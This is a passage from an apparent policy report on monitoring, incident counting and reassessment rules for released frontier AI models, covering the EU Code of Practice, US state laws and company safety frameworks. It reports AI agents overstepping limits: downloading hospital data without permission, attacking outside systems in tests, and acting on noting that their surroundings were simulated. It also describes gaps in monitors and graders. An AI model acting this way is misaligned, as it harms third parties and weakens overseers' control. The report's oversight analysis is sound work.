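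Automated graders were unreliable too. An OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. Forlini reports that the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. Human reviewers at Anthropic also wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer.

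### Effects on risk ratings and tests

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August mainly because of the unsanctioned attacks on real systems, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The blog says Anthropic acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". The change was therefore partly a precaution. In one of the incidents, models being tested by the UK's AISI took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

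These incidents do not show that any released model had become more dangerous. The test versions ran without the filters that protect the public versions, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its first three incidents. But the incidents revealed a propensity whose severity pre-release testing had not predicted.

Anthropic also added new tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without attacking something outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before acting, the newer models always described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

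After the false tip and the related cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's listed responses to its incidents include stronger security, better grading and a block on live internet access during training and evaluation, but no new risk rating.

### What the published rates measure

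Some providers publish misconduct rates from their monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, lists several from Anthropic. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds or thousands in one run.

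The violation rate can be much higher per run than per completion. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, a million completions would include 100 violations. If violations occurred independently, a run of 1,000 completions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Real violations probably cluster in a few runs, so the share of affected runs would be lower, but the published rate doesn't show by how much.

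Anthropic's break-ins illustrate the same problem. The first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The larger search covered seven such runs among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from runs with little or no opportunity to reach outside systems. An estimate of how often a model attacks a real system when it can should ideally count only runs with a working internet connection. The 141,006 figure is too high because it includes every run that might have had one.

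The rates also depend on what the monitor reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic uses two monitors on its internal traffic, with different sampling rates. One checks all completions with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds, but reads only the completion. It could miss a sequence of actions that look harmless separately. Internal traffic also differs from customers' traffic, so a rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

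### When a count goes up

If agent runs grow fourfold and incidents rise from 5 to 20, the incident rate per run is unchanged, but the total harm may have quadrupled. A company needs the rate to decide whether a new model behaves worse than the last one, and a government preparing for the consequences also needs the total.

Published counts are also hard to interpret because they include only incidents that a provider has found and has chosen, or been required, to disclose. In the invented example below, a provider at first finds a quarter of its incidents and publishes a quarter of those. Any one of four changes raises the published count from 5 to 20.

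| Situation | Agent runs | Actual incidents | Found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Agents run four times as often | 4 million | 320 | 80 | 20 |
| Agents misbehave four times as often | 1 million | 320 | 80 | 20 |
| Monitoring finds every incident | 1 million | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| The provider must publish all it finds | 1 million | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Only the first two changes increase the harm. An outsider who knew only the published count couldn't tell any of them apart.

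OpenAI's disclosures show how a new reporting practice can affect incident counts. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI published in September, the first under its new disclosure framework. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most of them happened in May or June, and the earliest in January, but they look like an autumn surge when sorted by publication date.

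Sorting incidents by event date can make recent months look quieter than they were, because their records may not have been searched yet. A provider can correct for this if it knows how quickly past incidents were found. If it usually finds a quarter of incidents within a month, three known incidents from the latest month suggest a true total of about 12. The correction stops working when detection speeds up, as it probably did at OpenAI once the company monitored all its training and evaluation traffic. OpenAI also blocked live internet access in those runs, which should have reduced the number of new incidents.

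Counting incidents also gives equal weight to events that differ in size and severity. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and OpenAI's wiki incident involved thousands of posts. A tip in a spam folder and a break-in at a company each count as one incident. Publishing each incident's severity, number of runs and number of people affected would make the counts easier to compare.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises a problem with incentives. Duties to report an incident start when a company knows about it, and Anthropic's search shows how much work it can take to find out. A provider that searches less will have less to report and may look safer than a more careful competitor. If providers published how many runs they searched and how, outsiders could more easily tell a low incident rate from a superficial search.

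### What a provider can't see

The companies found most of these incidents by searching records of their own training and tests, which they could keep and read freely. But customers' conversations can contain medical details, legal advice or information about unreleased products. If companies store them, they can leak, and staff may read more than they need. Anthropic's limits on reading customers' conversations slowed its diagnosis of Claude's faults in August 2025.

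Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes each request and reply once the reply is sent. The provider may still be able to run a filter before deletion, but it has to know what kind of failure to filter for. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, and only then searched its old tests. Without stored transcripts, it could not have found the old cases, though it could have watched for new ones.

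Short retention periods can erase the record of an incident before anyone investigates it. Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. If OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30 days, the record of the Medicare breach would have been gone by 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which its security team had documented the breach. Anthropic's January incident would have required keeping records for about seven months. Keeping every customer's conversations that long would be hard to justify for the sake of finding a few rare failures. A provider could instead keep flagged sessions for longer, along with a list of tool actions without the conversation text. The list would help investigators find unexpected internet connections, but not judge whether a user had authorized them.

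When customers use a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may hold the logs, and the provider may receive only billing totals or abuse reports. An attacker can also split the work between the provider's own endpoint and a reseller, so neither company sees enough to become suspicious.

A provider that can search only some of its agent runs can't reliably estimate total incidents by scaling up the number it finds. If it can search 70% of runs and finds 14 incidents there, the total would be 20 if the other 30% had the same rate. If the rate there were three times as high, because people with something to hide prefer channels without logs, the total would be 32. The provider can't tell from the searchable logs which figure is closer to the truth, so it needs to report the share of runs it could search along with its incident count.

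## Rules on when a released model must be assessed again

A provider holds most of the evidence that a released model's risk has changed, so laws and company policies mainly set out when the provider must reassess the model and whom it must tell. The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a large scale.

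### How the EU Code works

Before release, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the provider has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

After release, the provider runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at certain trigger points. It chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, which is its written policy on managing severe risks. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, more computing time per answer, a wider group of users or a new tool. If the results are worrying, the provider assesses the model in more depth.

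The provider must also monitor the model in use. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders to find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider with its own chatbot or coding tool must monitor the model inside that product. Monitoring the endpoint alone would miss faults like those in Claude Code.

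Outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning where it exists. The provider selects the evaluators using criteria it has published. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

The provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". It has such grounds if, for example, a condition named in the report has been met. The table pairs the Code's other examples with comparable events.

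| Ground for an update | Comparable event |
|---|---|
| Further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can or tends to do | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| The model's use, or the products that contain it, change materially | The release of the Gemini app for iPhones |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | The break-in at Hugging Face |
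| Better test methods appear, or other evidence suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong | AISI's higher scores with larger token budgets |

The last ground is important because it applies to unchanged models, which many rules written around product updates would not cover.

When a deliberate change calls for a new report, the provider must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

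Providers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can access) haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one.

A provider could claim the exception for unchanged models even after outsiders have built better scaffolds for its model, arguing that the same weights and tools mean the same capabilities. The ground about better test methods should still require an update in that case, but only if the provider notices the improvement and considers it material.

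### Adding web browsing to an unchanged model

Suppose a provider adds web browsing to a model it assessed four months ago, without changing the weights. The Code counts versions of a model with different tools as the same model, so the provider doesn't need to write a new Model Report, but it may have to update the old one.

A provider may not have to assess a model again when it turns on a new tool, if it has already tested the model with that tool. The Code requires providers to test a model with the tools they plan to give it or are considering. If the provider tested the model with browsing four months ago and found the risk acceptable, turning browsing on doesn't undermine that conclusion.

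If it didn't, access to additional tools is one of the listed grounds, but only when the change is material. The provider decides whether it is. The provider may run a lighter evaluation first, though the Code requires one at this point only if the provider's own framework makes a new tool a trigger.

| Provider's decision | What it must do | What the AI Office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing is material | Finish a full assessment before release | The updated report, within five business days of the provider's internal approval |
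| Browsing is not material | Nothing before release | The public announcement, then browsing in the next six-monthly report if one is due |

Even in the first case, the provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval for the change. The provider could approve its report on a Monday, release browsing on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

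In the second case, the wording of the six-month rule helps the AI Office, because the exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially". Browsing changes what the model can access, so the provider can no longer use that exception, even if it considers the change minor. Four months had already passed when browsing was released, so a report would be due about two months later, unless another exception applied.

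### Should "material" have a number?

The Code gives no numerical threshold for a material change. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks without browsing and 24% with it, in 200 attempts each. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the true effect of browsing could be anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. Providers might disagree about whether that result shows a material change.

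A numerical threshold for material change would make providers' decisions comparable. It would also stop a provider from deciding what counts as material after seeing the result, when it has a product ready to release. A control chart's limit likewise sets the criterion before new results come in.

The main objection to a numerical threshold for reassessment is that the parts of a risk profile have no common unit. A threshold for capability scores would have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Tests can also become too easy to measure further gains, as many of Anthropic's did with Opus 4.6, and a model that already scores close to 100% can't trigger a rule that requires a 5-point rise.

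Measuring small changes is expensive too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a provider needs about 1,100 independent attempts with each version. At AISI's average of $10 a run, testing both versions on one set of tasks would cost about $22,000. A provider that ran only 50 attempts would probably find no significant change, so a badly written rule would let it avoid reassessment by testing less.

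Providers could also split up their updates. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, five updates that each add 4 points would take a model from 20% to 40% without triggering an assessment. Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed version, instead of with the previous version, would prevent this.

A single numerical threshold for all of Europe would therefore work badly, but each provider could set its own. Providers already have to state in their Model Reports which conditions would invalidate the safety case. Where a suitable test exists, the AI Office could ask them to express those conditions as numbers, such as "the upper end of the margin of error for success on these tasks exceeds 30%". It could then check each provider's later decisions against those numbers.

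### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A provider can avoid some of these duties for a model that is similar to a safe reference model, which must have either completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before July 2025. The new model counts as similar for a particular risk if the provider foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference in its design, tools or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

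A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk, and the provider doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. This saves work on small or older models and leaves evaluators more time for the riskiest ones.

Equal scores in the benchmark comparison don't prove equal ability. If two models each solve 60% of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is almost 10 percentage points. The Code tells providers to allow a wide safety margin for such errors, but again gives no number.

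Providers may also disregard minor increases in capability. These increases could add up if providers compared each model only with the one before it, but the requirement that a reference model has completed the full assessment limits this. However, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having done so, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

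### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. As in Europe, the provider would decide whether browsing counts, but the public can read the test it claims to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

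New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time.

The laws and the EU Code differ most on how quickly a company has to report an incident.

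| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

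The European reporting periods begin when the provider learns that its model was involved, so they speed up reporting but not detection. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit would have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling the Australian agency, but not the weeks it took to find the breach.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit is too slow to catch faults like those in Claude Code, the longest of which lasted 34 days. But auditors could review a year's changes and check whether the provider applied its own definition of a substantial modification consistently, which nobody outside the company can do now.

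Auditors may start sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before they have common standards to apply. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn under export controls, not under any rule about reassessment.

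### When companies say they will test again

Anthropic once had the clearest numerical trigger for reassessment. Under its first policy, it tested a model again after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) or three months of improvements made after the main training. In 2024 it extended the three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits in its version history that one round of tests finished three days late, and it also found that the three-month interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

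Anthropic removed that trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. The information in a report can be up to 30 days old on publication, so it could be about seven months old just before the next report. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

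Neither of these off-schedule triggers explicitly includes a new tool or a better scaffold for a released model. Anthropic would cover those changes in its next regular report. Still, a regular report on every public model is more useful for old models than a trigger that depends on new training.

OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The foundation is still OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features or fine-tuning access, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Adding browsing could qualify, but OpenAI decides whether the earlier reports still apply.

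Google DeepMind's commitment is looser. In the version that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored, the company says its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It doesn't promise to stress-test its safeguards at regular intervals. Microsoft, by contrast, committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to measure gains from fine-tuning and tools. The South Korean company Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

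#### Scores for twelve frameworks

The same study, first published in December 2025, compares all twelve companies that issued frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Researchers at SaferAI drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed them.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher without new ideas.

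The scores on reassessment were especially low. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they test, and seven scored that low on accounting for improvements after training. Nine scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release. Anthropic got full marks for testing frequency, but that score was based on a numerical trigger it has since dropped.

The researchers scored what companies promised, not what they did, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

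### Changes to the rules themselves

Companies revise their frameworks, and outsiders can find a weakened commitment as hard to notice as a changed model. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) follows 710 commitments through 12 revisions of the same twelve companies' frameworks, using every public version that could be found. For each material change, it examines whether readers would learn of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

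Companies published such an account for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts fully identified 36% of these changes. For another 34%, they named the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and they left out the remaining 30%. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Companies sometimes removed numbers too. For example, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

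The best remedy was a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. Anthropic was the only company to publish redlines, but it did not publish one for its largest rewrite, in February 2026. In its account of that revision, Anthropic did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two of these models agreed with the final codes on whether a change was material, but agreed much less often on whether the company had fully announced it. In a sample of 50 items, the share not fully identified was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. The study also can't show that companies meant to hide anything.

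This can happen under both legal regimes. California requires a company to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Under the EU Code, a company must add a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A general explanation can satisfy either duty. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Until that is required, anyone who relies on a company's retest trigger should keep a dated copy of the framework, because companies replaced nine files without changing the version label or the web address, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

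### What regulators can see

Providers are the AI Office's main source of information. A Model Report has to include the system prompt, the results of relevant evaluations with at least five random samples from each, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Incident reports eventually have to give the cause of the incident and any related patterns the provider found through monitoring. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of how the model fits into the provider's products.

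A regulator can check what a provider reports. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission demand information, test a model through its endpoint or with access to the source code, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Act allowed the Commission to fine providers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator could also run the cheap endpoint tests that outside auditors use, and ask for an explanation when a test indicates a change that the provider hasn't reported.

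Regulators seldom see usage logs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the information available after release into three kinds.

| Kind of data | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Where companies use a model, by sector, country and type of product | Mostly voluntary reports and surveys; a few providers publish general statistics |
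| Application usage | How people and agents use a product, from activity logs, feedback and reports of flaws | Practices vary, few standards exist, and logs raise privacy concerns |
| Impacts and incidents | Harm to people and wider social or economic effects | Public databases are voluntary and hard to combine |

For the model with browsing, integration data would show how many products had turned browsing on, and incident data would show whether anyone had come to harm. Only application logs could show, before an attack succeeded, whether people had begun using the model to plan one, and those logs may belong to thousands of businesses that built products on it. Collecting these kinds of data systematically and linking them is an open problem, according to Ziosi and colleagues. For now, the AI Office could ask the provider for a summary of the provider's own logs, but it would first need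 a reason.
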